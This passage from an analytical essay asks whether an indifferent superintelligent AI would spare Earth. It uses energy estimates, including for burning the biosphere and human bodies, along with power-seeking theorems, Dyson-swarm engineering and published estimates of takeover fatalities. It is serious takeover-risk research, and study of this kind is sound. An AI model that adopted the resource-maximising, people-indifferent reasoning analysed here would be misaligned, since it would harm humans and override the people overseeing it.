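We can test this using the average sunlight on a square metre. Earth's surface has four times the area of its disc, so the average over day and night is a quarter of 1,361 watts, or 340 watts. This adds up to 29 megajoules (million joules) a day. The energy in living things, spread over the planet's whole surface, is 38 megajoules per square metre. That equals about 1.3 days of sunlight, which matches the 31 hours above.

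Most of Earth's surface is ocean, though, which contains little living matter. According to *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest*, land covers about 30% of the planet and holds 85% of its biomass. For land alone, the ratio of energy stored in living things to energy from a day's sunlight rises to 3.6. *The Woody Planet* cites an estimate that forests store close to 80% of all biomass. They cover about 41 million square kilometres, or 8% of Earth's surface, so a square metre of forest holds about 13 times as much energy as it receives from a day's sunlight.

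| Area | Energy in living things per square metre | Days of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | Days of sunlight at ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole surface | 38 megajoules | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Land | 107 megajoules | 3.6 | 7 |
| Forest | 375 megajoules | 13 | 23 |

Soares's figure is about right for forests and somewhat high for land in general. For the whole planet, it is nearly eight times too high if the AI collects sunlight in space and about four times too high if it does so on the ground. He may have had forests in mind, since they hold nearly all the fuel.

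The correction barely affects his argument, which requires only that an AI get more energy from the biosphere than it uses to harvest it. Wood clearly meets that condition, because people have heated their homes with it for thousands of years. Evaporating the water in living wood uses roughly an eighth of the heat.

Comparing the energy stored in plants with a single day of sunlight makes burning them look better than it is. Suppose an AI could either harvest the plants on an average square metre of land and burn them in a power station that turns 40% of the heat into electricity, or cover that square metre with a solar panel that is 20% efficient. The panel would have produced more electricity after about two weeks, or about seven weeks in forest, and would stay ahead for as long as it lasted. The AI could also burn the plants and then install the panel, which would give it the most energy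 and leave nothing alive on the land.

### Energy in human bodies

Human bodies contain about 65 million tonnes of carbon. At Schramski and colleagues' figure of 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, burning them all would release 2.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 13 seconds. This is probably too low, because fat and protein release more energy per tonne of carbon than wood does. A reasonable estimate of 10 megajoules per kilogram of body mass gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules for everyone. Earth receives that much sunlight in 23 seconds, and the Sun emits it in about ten billionths of a second.

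On this estimate, an average person of just under 50 kilograms contains about as much energy as 14 litres of petrol. Someone who uses energy at 100 watts would exhaust that in roughly eight weeks. The estimate is plausible because people can survive without food for close to that long. Burning every human body would power present-day civilisation for a little over two days.

Nuclear reactions would release far more energy than chemical ones. Fusing all the hydrogen in human bodies into helium would yield roughly as much energy as the Sun emits in 0.06 seconds, but the oceans contain far more hydrogen.

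Matter can release at most 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, the amount Einstein's equation E = mc² gives for converting all of its mass into energy. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with ordinary matter. If an AI could, humanity's 390 million tonnes would yield 3.5 × 10²⁸ joules, about as much as the Sun emits in a minute and a half. The Sun loses more than four million tonnes of mass every second in the light it emits. An AI that could convert any matter this way would get as much energy from a kilogram of granite as from a kilogram of human tissue.

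### Why a store can matter to an AI in a hurry

In a year, Earth receives about 285 times as much energy from the Sun as all living things contain, and the Sun should keep shining for billions of years. Living things can be burned only once, so for an AI with a long-term project and enough solar collectors, they would add very little to the energy available from sunlight.

Letting the plants regrow would not help much. Photosynthesis stores about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year, an average of 63 terawatts. That is about three times what civilisation uses, but less than one part in 2,500 of the sunlight Earth receives. An AI that wanted a continuing supply of energy from the land would get much more from solar panels.

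The energy stored in living things would matter much more to an AI that had just gained control of Earth and had few solar collectors of its own. That energy would run present-day civilisation for about 30 years. The AI could also use it as fast as it could build furnaces, whereas a solar panel's output is limited by the light that falls on it. Soares suggests that the extra energy could speed up an AI's thinking, engineering or space probes, letting it reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

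A simple model gives an upper limit on the time an AI could save by burning living things for energy. Suppose the AI invests all its energy in building more equipment, and its power supply doubles every year. If K is the energy it has already invested in equipment and S is the energy in a store it can burn at once, burning the store saves it log₂(1 + S ÷ K) years. If the AI starts with civilisation's 20 terawatts, K is about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, and burning the whole biosphere saves it about four and a half years. If it already collects all the sunlight that reaches Earth, burning the biosphere saves it only 31 hours. Burning human bodies alone would save it about two days in the first case and 23 seconds in the second.

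These are upper limits, because no AI could harvest every forest at once, and burning them that fast would release a lot of heat on the planet where its machines were. Coal would also be a better fuel. A seam one metre thick holds about 90 times as much energy per square metre as forest does, and people have already dug the mines.

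## Does a small share give an indifferent AI a reason to leave Earth alone?

A small share does not by itself give an indifferent AI a reason to leave Earth alone. If more resources always help such an AI, it gains by taking anything that yields more resources than the taking uses up, and neither amount depends on how much else the solar system contains. There are exceptions, such as an AI that can finish what it set out to do or one with better uses for its machines, but they depend on the AI's goals and the resources it would have to use, not on Earth's size.

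### The missing premise

The reply from size is that an AI would leave Earth alone because Earth's share is tiny. This depends on a further premise, that an agent ignores whatever is a small part of what it has or could have. People who give the reply rarely state this premise, perhaps because it seems obviously true of the rich, as when a millionaire walks past a penny on the pavement.

But she leaves the penny there because the few seconds it takes to pick up are worth more to her than a penny, not because it is a small part of her fortune. If her bank offered to add a penny to her account at no trouble to her, she would have no reason to refuse. Rich people tend to value their time highly, so sums that are small compared with their wealth are often not worth the time it takes to collect them. An AI that can build more machines to do its work would not necessarily be short of time in the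 same way.

Suppose the AI already has resources W, a new resource would yield y, and taking it would use up c. Taking it would leave the AI with W + y − c, a gain of y − c. If more resources always serve its goal better, the AI benefits from taking the new one whenever y is greater than c, however large W is.

This is true even if each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the one before. Suppose the value of resources to the AI grows with their natural logarithm, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If the AI already had the rest of the Sun's output, the light that Earth intercepts would add about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to that value. This gain is tiny, but the AI would gain nothing by leaving the light alone.

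The smaller Earth's share is, the less an AI would gain by using it, and the weaker a reason to spare it could be and still outweigh that gain. Slight concern for people could therefore be decisive, but a wholly indifferent AI would weigh the gain only against the drawbacks to itself.

### The billionaire's $77

The billionaire in Yudkowsky's 2024 thread is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who then had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would never miss it.

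Some readers objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault could spend $77 on something if he wanted to, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his having $170 billion. He added that even if Arnault gave $77 at a time to randomly chosen purposes, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts. There are far more possible purposes than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

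Another objection is that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, not asking for a gift. This is more like asking the new owner of your company to keep paying your small pension, and many people who would refuse a stranger's request for money would agree to that. But they would agree because they recognise property, past service or need, and an indifferent AI gives no weight to any of these.

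The comparison shows that wealth doesn't make anyone generous, but the wealthy plainly don't collect every $77 within reach. To show that an AI would take Earth's sunlight, we also have to consider what it would have to give up to do so.

Some people expect that we could keep our sunlight by trading with the AI. They cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. By specialising and trading, one cuts its working time from 26 hours to 25 and the other from 50 hours to 45. But the principle only compares trading with not trading when both countries survive and keep their land, and doesn't cover the option of taking the other country's land. Being able to do useful work also wouldn't guarantee our sunlight. Horses could still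 pull loads after cars arrived, but for many owners the work was no longer worth the price of the hay. To be sure of keeping our sunlight, we would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight, and an AI far better than us at engineering could probably make something it valued more.

### A model of an indifferent agent

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. The model divides a universe into regions, each in some state, and at every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, including machines and techniques as well as matter and energy. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources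 or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. An agent indifferent to Earth would score a living planet and a lifeless one the same, so it would act here only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a way of acting in a region that returns everything the agent put in and at some point produces something extra. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first, but the panels later generate enough to make up for it. Under their formal definition, though, the agent must get back what it put in at every time step, so the panels qualify only if each step is longer than the time they take to generate the energy used to make them.

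Their first theorem is weak. Suppose an agent is indifferent to Earth and has a best possible plan, and that it could gain resources from Earth using only resources the plan leaves idle. Then at least one best plan includes taking something from Earth, but a plan that leaves Earth alone might be just as good.

The second theorem adds the condition that the agent has a use for what it takes. If a cheap lunch on Earth would supply the resources for a plan that scores higher than anything the agent could achieve in the other regions without Earth's resources, then every best plan takes something from Earth. Earth's share of the universe does not appear in either theorem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a third theorem, which shows that an agent that cares about Earth to a limited extent still takes from it if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

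In a toy world that illustrates the theorems, every region contains the same number of bits, each of them 0, 1 or X. The agent can get one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose a universe has a million regions of ten bits each. One is Earth, which the agent is indifferent to, and the others contain at least ten 0s in total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan burns at least nine of Earth's ten bits, even though Earth is only a millionth of this universe.

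To see why, suppose the agent finished with two of Earth's bits unburned. If any 0 was left elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of those two bits and used the energy to change the 0 into a 1. If no 0 was left, it must have burned a bit outside Earth, because the eight bits it burned on Earth could not have supplied enough energy to change ten 0s. It would have ended with one more 1 if it had spared that bit and burned Earth's last two instead.

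In the toy world, the agent strips Earth almost bare because each bit is as easy to burn as the last and the agent always has a use for the energy. The general theorem shows only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as the ore from one mine. To show that it would take enough to make Earth uninhabitable, we would have to check that taking more still gained the agent more resources than it used up, and that the agent still had a use for them.

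Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply their model to Tipler's claim that AIs will leave Earth for good. They accept that space may be a better place to cool computers and collect sunlight, but they write that "it is not sufficient to argue that there is much more energy available elsewhere". Soares later answered the question about mining asteroids the same way.

To show that Earth is worth harvesting, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give rounded figures for an average square metre of land. It receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it contain about 100 million joules. The factor of ten that Soares later quoted from memory may well come from these figures.

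### What it would cost to take Earth's matter

Lifting matter off a planet takes an energy of at least half the square of the escape speed for each kilogram. For Earth this is about 63 megajoules, roughly the energy in two litres of petrol.

Suppose an AI makes each kilogram into a one-square-metre solar collector in space, at Earth's distance from the Sun. At 20% efficiency the collector produces 272 watts, or 23.5 megajoules a day, so in just under three days it generates as much energy as it took to lift it. The table shows the same calculation for other sources of matter, excluding the energy needed to move the matter between orbits.

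| Source | Energy to escape (megajoules per kilogram) | Time for the collector to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.8 | 3 hours |
| Mercury | 9 | 9 hours |
| Mars | 13 | 13 hours |
| Venus | 54 | 2.3 days |
| Earth | 63 | 2.7 days |
| Jupiter | 1,800 | 2.5 months |
| Sun | 190,000 | 22 years |

These figures are too favourable, because rockets waste most of their energy and turning rock into collectors takes a lot more. But even if the total were fifty times the energy needed to lift the rock, a collector made from Earth's rock would gather that much energy in about four and a half months.

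The table also shows that Earth is a poor first source of matter, since the same energy lifts seven times as much from Mercury, where nobody lives. An AI that wanted collectors in space would use Mercury and the Moon first if it could reach them easily. But this only affects the order in which it would take things, and the calculation for Earth would be the same when the AI got to it.

Energy stops being a reason to dismantle Earth once the AI has enough solar collectors. A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance has an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Covering it with collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre would take about 85% of Mercury's mass. Those collectors would catch nearly all of the Sun's light, so adding more made from Earth would provide almost no extra energy.

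Dismantling all of Earth would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, just over five weeks of output from a complete set of collectors at 20% efficiency. If the AI wanted only the sunlight that Earth intercepts, it would need about 230 million years to recover that energy. It would do far better to build more collectors from Mercury's matter and put them between Earth and the Sun, where they would take nine hours to collect as much energy as was used to lift them. This would leave Earth intact but block its sunlight, killing nearly everyone.

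An AI would therefore dismantle Earth only if it wanted the matter for something besides collecting sunlight, such as computers, spacecraft or equipment to shed waste heat. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to matter as well as energy, but we can't say how much matter would be enough for a particular AI without knowing what it is building.

### Human bodies as ore

Human bodies would be a poor source of materials or energy if an AI collected them on their own. They contain hardly any of the silicon or metal that a solar collector needs. Burning an average body in a power station that was 40% efficient would give about 200 megajoules of electricity, which the one-square-metre collector produces in eight or nine days.

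People are also spread thinly. There is on average one person for roughly every 1.8 hectares of land, and the top metre of soil on that much land has a mass of about 27,000 tonnes. If that person's body were mixed into the soil, it would make up about two grams per tonne. Mining companies dig up rock with that little gold in it, but nobody would do that for carbon.

An AI would therefore probably have better things to do than collect people, especially since they would resist. But an AI that was already stripping the land for soil and rock would have a reason not to spare the people there if working around them was more trouble than not, even if it gained nothing from their bodies.

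### When an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone

An AI might have a goal it can complete. In the toy world, if every bit outside Earth were already a 1, the agent would gain nothing by burning Earth's bits. Gallow's AI, which only wants to fetch a quart of milk, is in much the same position once it has delivered it. Such an AI has no reason to take Earth, though its indifference also gives it no reason to spare Earth.

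In his thread, Yudkowsky doubts that this case can be relied on. He argues that an AI with a hundred desires would still want more energy if it could always use more to satisfy just one of them a little better. He also argues that an AI content with a modest result might get it by building a second AI that was not so easily satisfied. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the same of agents that "satisfice", which means accepting any plan that is good enough. But building a powerful maximiser is only one of many plans such an agent would accept, and the theorems don't show that it would choose that one.

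Suppose the value of resources to an AI rises toward a limit as it gets more of them but never reaches it. The limit alone would not make a wholly indifferent AI leave Earth alone, because each extra unit still adds some value. The AI would take Earth if doing so used fewer resources than it provided and had no other downside. But the gain could become so small that a slight risk or a short delay would outweigh it.

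In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent loses nothing by delay, because it scores only the final state of the universe and can take as many steps as it likes. It also acts in every region at every step, so working on Earth never takes it away from work elsewhere. A real AI would have limited machines and computing power. If it could always use them better somewhere else, it might never get round to Earth.

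Limited attention is probably the best reason to think an indifferent AI would spare us, but it is a less secure protection than it looks. An AI short of machines has a reason to build more, which would take more matter and energy. As it used up the easier sources, the remaining ones would become its best options. Limited attention would protect us only while the AI kept finding new opportunities as fast as it built machines to use them.

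An AI could also discount the future steeply, valuing later results much less than immediate ones. If it discounts continuously at a rate of r per day, a collector that lasts indefinitely and yields 23.5 megajoules a day is worth 23.5 ÷ r megajoules to it now. If the collector takes 63 megajoules to build, it is worth building unless r is above about 37% a day. If it takes fifty times as much energy to build, the limit falls to about 0.75% a day. An AI with that discount rate would value energy a year from now at about 7% of the same energy today.

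An AI that impatient might never take Earth's rock for use in space. But it would also prefer whatever it could use soonest, and if it starts on Earth, that could well be things on Earth.

### What the theorems do and don't show

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises several theorems about AIs that seek resources or power. He finds it plausible that an agent with no concern for people would take their resources, but considers this unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He objects that the theorems give no reason to expect an AI to be that indifferent to people.

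Thorstad says that designers could simply make the agent in the toy world give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is optimistic, because developers train today's AI systems and can't directly set how much weight a system gives to humans. Also, an agent in the toy world that cares about Earth turns as many of Earth's bits as it can into 1s, whatever the inhabitants might have preferred. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how much weight a real AI would give each region.

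Thorstad makes a more general version of this objection in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Like Gallow, he distinguishes between what is useful to agents and what they pursue. He adds that agents can pursue something without going as far as permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

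Thorstad reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, as evidence that AIs may understand such limits. It answered that it would not, and gave moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do, but it counts against the idea that an AI must follow an instruction without understanding what people meant.

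The 2026 paper mainly responds to theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which usually means not letting anyone shut it down. In a thought experiment called Dreamland, Thorstad replaces the single state of being shut down with a huge, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents should now choose Dreamland, because it offers the most options. If we think a clever agent would see that these states are all much the same, we shouldn't predict its behaviour by counting options.

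Dreamland is a good objection to counting options, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't use that method. They assume an agent is indifferent to Earth, giving every state of it the same score, and work out what the agent would do. The weak point of their argument is the assumption of indifference.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an AI with random desires would be no more likely than not to seek resources. But he finds it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, lead to more choices later and, in many situations, preserve its own desires. He also rejects the assumption that taking things would have little downside for a superintelligence. A downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know the downsides without knowing its desires. An AI that wanted to calculate pi without interruption might not want to stop to take things, even if doing so used little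 energy.

The payback times above are therefore relevant only to an AI that treats energy as a means to something else and has no strong preference about how it gets that energy. Gallow's random AI is not indifferent to Earth. If it draws a separate desire for every way the world could be, it will almost certainly prefer some states of Earth to others. So his results don't contradict Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, which are about an agent with no such preference. His results aren't much comfort, though, because a random preference about Earth is no more likely to favour living people than any other arrangement of the same matter.

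Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that Gallow and Thorstad doubt. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is practically certain to prefer a choice that widens this range in every direction, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. He suggests that gaining energy, money or computing power comes close to widening the range in this way, because these resources help with almost any goal.

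Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, though, and then it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, with the other nine equally likely. The first option is better for an agent that only wants to avoid one disaster, while the second is better for an agent that wants one particular outcome, because it gives a chance of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such choices by power can predict what agents will prefer unless we know something about their goals.

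This uncertainty matters less if the AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would find such power attractive unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it required giving up a great deal. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter has power of this kind. Tarsney thinks the theorems may be of little use for predicting what an AI would do in a world of many competing AIs and institutions, where none could hope for so much power.

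He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, every one of them has complete power over the toppings. Matter and sunlight are harder to share. If an AI builds a computer out of the soil in a field, the farmer can no longer use that soil, and sunlight that the AI absorbs in space does not reach the crops.

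## What would it cost a superintelligence to leave Earth habitable?

To keep Earth much as it is under natural sunlight, an AI would have to give up at least one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, the share that Earth intercepts. It would also lose light that passes through gaps in its collectors but misses Earth, the resources needed to protect Earth from waste heat, Earth's own matter, and any time spent holding back its industry. With good engineering, the largest of these losses for an AI confined to the solar system would be Earth's matter, at three millionths of the solar system's total. For an AI that planned to settle other galaxies, delay would be by far the largest loss, though probably still less than a billionth of the resources it could reach.

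### Letting sunlight through

Nobody has designed a Dyson swarm in much detail, so the sizes below are rough estimates based on the diameters of the Sun and Earth and the distance between them.

One part in 2.2 billion is the right figure for an opening right next to Earth. Nearer the Sun, the opening has to be much wider, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth and light leaves every part of its face. If the opening is at a distance r from the Sun, and d is Earth's distance, then the width that shows all of Earth's day side the whole Sun is

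Sun's width × (1 − r ÷ d) + Earth's width × (r ÷ d)

| Position of the opening | Width (km) | Share of the Sun's output that passes through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 AU from the Sun | 978,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 AU from the Sun | 151,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.5 million km from Earth | 27,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100,000 km from Earth | 13,700 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A swarm at 0.3 AU therefore needs an opening about a million kilometres wide, and only about one part in 65,000 of the light that passes through it reaches Earth. The rest spreads over a disc about 6.5 million kilometres wide by the time it reaches Earth's distance from the Sun. The AI could put more collectors there to catch this light, with a small hole for Earth's share. At one kilogram per square metre, building them would take about 1.4% of the asteroid belt's mass. If they were 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, only about two parts per billion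 of the Sun's output would get past them.

The opening also has to follow Earth around the Sun once a year, while a collector at 0.3 AU orbits in 60 days. A collector in Earth's orbital plane would cross the opening every 72 days, taking about six hours each time. A flat collector could turn edge-on to the Sun during the crossing and block almost none of Earth's sunlight.

A simpler rule would be to keep collectors away from every place where they could block Earth's light at any time of year, leaving an empty band all the way around the swarm. At 0.3 AU, the band has to be 978,000 kilometres wide to keep the whole Sun visible from Earth. It covers about 1.1% of the sphere, compared with about 0.004% if the Sun were a point. The 1.1% is more than 300 times the area of the moving opening, though collectors farther out could again catch most of the light.

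Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't keep the band empty, because every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice, so the collectors would have to hover. *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes "statites", sails so light that the push of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) calculates that they could weigh only about 0.8 grams per square metre, similar to the thinnest gold leaf. Alternatively, hovering collectors could stay in the band, and each could let light through for the roughly 30 hours a year when Earth was behind it.

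Earth's gravity would also disturb the collectors' orbits. According to *Ground to Dust* (2025), collectors in a complete, unguided swarm can start colliding within a single orbit, or about two months at 0.3 AU. Fragments from each collision then destroy more collectors until only dust remains. *Dust to Dust* (2026) lists planets among the disturbances that can start this process by making orbits cross. An AI would have to steer its collectors whether or not it spared Earth, but if it had dismantled the other planets, Earth would be the main body left to disturb them.

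The extra steering would not be difficult. Even at Earth's closest, its pull on a collector at 0.3 AU is less than a thousandth of the force of sunlight on the collector, assuming a mass of one kilogram per square metre. A mirror could cancel this pull by tilting about a fiftieth of a degree, losing less than one part in ten million of its light. This loss is still over a hundred times Earth's share of the sunlight, but it is an upper limit because Earth's pull on an orbiting collector mostly cancels out over time. Thinner mirrors would also need to tilt far less.

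### Keeping Earth cool

An opening in the swarm would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the AI's machines would give off heat. Wright points out that a swarm could not store a star's energy for long. The energy has to leave as waste heat or in a more orderly form, such as laser beams or newly made matter.

In Soares's example, an AI encloses the Sun and Earth freezes, which would happen if the AI sent most of the energy out of the solar system. If it used the energy inside Earth's orbit, for computing, for example, the swarm would give off about as much infrared radiation as the Sun now gives off light. Earth reflects less infrared than visible light, so by a simple energy balance, it would warm by about 25 °C. It would also be dark, and the plants would die.

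Letting sunlight through as well would make the heat worse. Averaged over its surface, Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the swarm's infrared could add as much as 340 more. The same simple balance gives about 70 °C of warming, not counting the heat trapped by extra water vapour in the air. An AI that left a hole for Earth's sunlight but did nothing else would therefore still kill nearly everyone.

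The AI could keep the swarm's waste heat from reaching Earth with a screen that reflected infrared. If the swarm orbited 0.3 AU from the Sun, a screen 1.5 million kilometres from Earth would have to be just under a million kilometres wide to hide it, with a small hole to let sunlight through. At one kilogram per square metre, the screen would have about 1/3,300 of the asteroid belt's mass. The collectors that catch stray light near Earth would already cover this area, so the AI could build the screen into them. The screen would need steering and repairs for as long as anyone lived on Earth, but it would take almost none of the swarm's power, because the heat it reflected would already be waste.

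Sending the energy away in beams would also help. Wright calculates that a swarm at 1 AU would run at about 117 °C if all its energy ended up as heat, but at about −113 °C if the useful energy left as beams or matter. Only 3% of the sunlight would become waste heat in the second case, at the theoretical limit of efficiency. For a swarm just inside Earth's orbit, this would warm the planet by about 3 °C.

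### A swarm of solar cells

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters 2025) reaches a much less favorable result for a swarm made of solar cells, which lose efficiency when hot. pv magazine reports that a sphere at 1 AU would reach about 127 °C and convert at most 25% of the light. Cells closer to the Sun would be even hotter, so Peters concluded that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit would suit both the cells and life on Earth.

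Earth would then be inside the sphere, receiving heat from every direction as well as sunlight. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere would warm Earth by about 140 °C. Peters's alternative is a partial swarm that covers 22% of a sphere at 2.13 AU, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. It would warm Earth by less than 3 °C, which is about as much warming as people are on course to cause themselves.

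Sparing Earth limits the swarm to 4% only if the limit comes from Earth's climate rather than the supply of silicon. Peters's abstract presents the figure as a result of the available material. Universe Today describes it as a compromise with the climate.

A rough calculation suggests that silicon would be the limit only for an AI that couldn't use Venus. Peters's partial swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about an eighth of the combined mass of the Moon, Mercury and Mars. Those bodies could just about supply it if, like Earth, they are roughly 15% silicon. A complete sphere at the same distance would need about 5.9 × 10²³ kilograms, an eighth of the mass of Venus. An AI that could dismantle Venus would therefore have enough silicon to complete the sphere, and the only reason to stop at the partial swarm would be that a complete sphere would warm Earth by more than 50 °C.

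To leave Earth habitable, an AI restricted to this design would have to stop at converting 4% of the Sun's output. A complete sphere with the same cells would convert about 18%, so the AI would give up nearly four-fifths of the available power. A slight concern for people would not be enough to justify that loss. The claim that an AI could spare Earth at little loss therefore depends on engineering as well as on Earth's small share of the sunlight.

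A superintelligence would probably have better options, though. It could combine the infrared screen with mirrors inside Earth's orbit and heat engines, which can run much hotter than solar cells. It could also build a complete sphere of collectors at 10 AU, roughly Saturn's distance from the Sun. The sphere would not block Earth's sunlight, and its collectors would be so cold that they warmed Earth by only about 4 °C. But at one kilogram per square metre, it would need 4.7 Earth masses, more than twice the mass of all four rocky planets combined, so the AI would have to make it much thinner or mine the giant planets.

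Peters told pv magazine that he had approached the subject partly with a sense of humour, and he wasn't trying to find the best design. His results show what could go wrong if an AI built its collectors in the wrong place, but they don't establish the least it would have to give up to keep Earth habitable.

### Earth's own matter

An AI that spares Earth also gives up most of the planet's matter. If it can use every kind of matter in the solar system, it gives up three parts per million of the total, which is about 6,600 times Earth's share of the sunlight. If it can use only the Moon and the rocky planets, it gives up about half of the available matter.

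These figures overstate what an AI that wants only energy would give up, since Mercury alone could supply the material for its collectors. If the AI always has a use for another computer or spacecraft, the main thing it would give up by leaving Earth habitable is matter.

Keeping Earth habitable doesn't require leaving every kilogram in place. If the AI took a thousandth of the planet's mass from deep underground, it would get two and a half times the mass of the asteroid belt, and nobody would notice the change in gravity. The difficulty would be removing the material without wrecking the surface. On the other hand, people might reasonably want to keep the Moon, which raises the tides. Keeping it would add 1.2% to the mass the AI gave up, and leaving it sunlit would add about 7% to the sunlight.

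### If the AI dismantles the Sun

The Sun contains 99.85% of the solar system's mass, so an AI that wanted as much matter as possible would eventually want to dismantle it. Some people who think about advanced AI expect this to happen within 10,000 years. They argue that an AI would need matter to build computers as well as energy to run them, and that a burning star wastes fuel the AI could save for later.

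Wright calculates that the Sun takes about 30 million years to emit as much energy as would be needed to pull it apart. Taking it apart in 10,000 years would therefore require about 3,000 times its present output. Fusion could provide this, since fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun. But if just 1% of the power used escaped as heat, Earth would receive about thirty times as much energy as it now gets from sunlight. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to work more slowly or build a screen that blocked almost all of this heat.

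Afterwards, Earth would need artificial light. Replacing all its sunlight would require fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, or nearly nine million tonnes a year, if all the energy became light. Over five billion years, this would use about one part in 45 billion of the Sun's mass. With lamps that were 40% efficient, the share would be about one part in 18 billion.

Lighting Earth with lamps would use a smaller share of the Sun's fuel than the share of sunlight Earth now receives, because the Sun will burn only about 5% of its mass in the next five billion years and the AI could also use the rest. The lamps could also leave out wavelengths that plants don't need, as long as Earth stayed warm enough.

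If the AI gradually moved half the Sun's mass beyond Earth's orbit, Earth would also drift out to twice its present distance from the Sun. Life there could not survive on natural sunlight, but lamps could travel with the planet. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion thinks an AI kind enough to spare Earth would probably be kind enough to beam light to it.

If people wanted to keep the actual Sun, the AI would have to give up far more. It could still collect the Sun's light, but would have to leave almost all the solar system's matter in place.

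### Keeping people without keeping Earth

An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and move everyone into shelters. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which he calls uploading. He expects shelters to take fewer resources than preserving Earth, and uploads to take fewer still.

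Growing everyone's food takes 60 to 80 terawatts of light, about two parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output. This is less than a two-thousandth of the sunlight Earth receives, because most of that sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and forests, or warms the planet without growing food.

The AI might also want to guard against people, who could build a rival to it. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 terawatts, or about 47 kilowatts for each person alive. That is more than 400 times the power a human body uses, and could power many guards. His estimate is for an AI that has already secured its position, and a weaker one might find people much harder to control.

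### What a delay would cost

The AI would also lose time if it held back industry on Earth to avoid ruining the climate. Greenblatt thinks this delay would be the AI's largest loss from keeping people alive, and that it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that preserving Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, and that uploading people would mean giving up perhaps a trillionth.

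Christiano gave similar figures in his 2023 reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing people, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If AI advanced as fast as MIRI expects, which he finds implausible, he thought the delay would be only hours or days.

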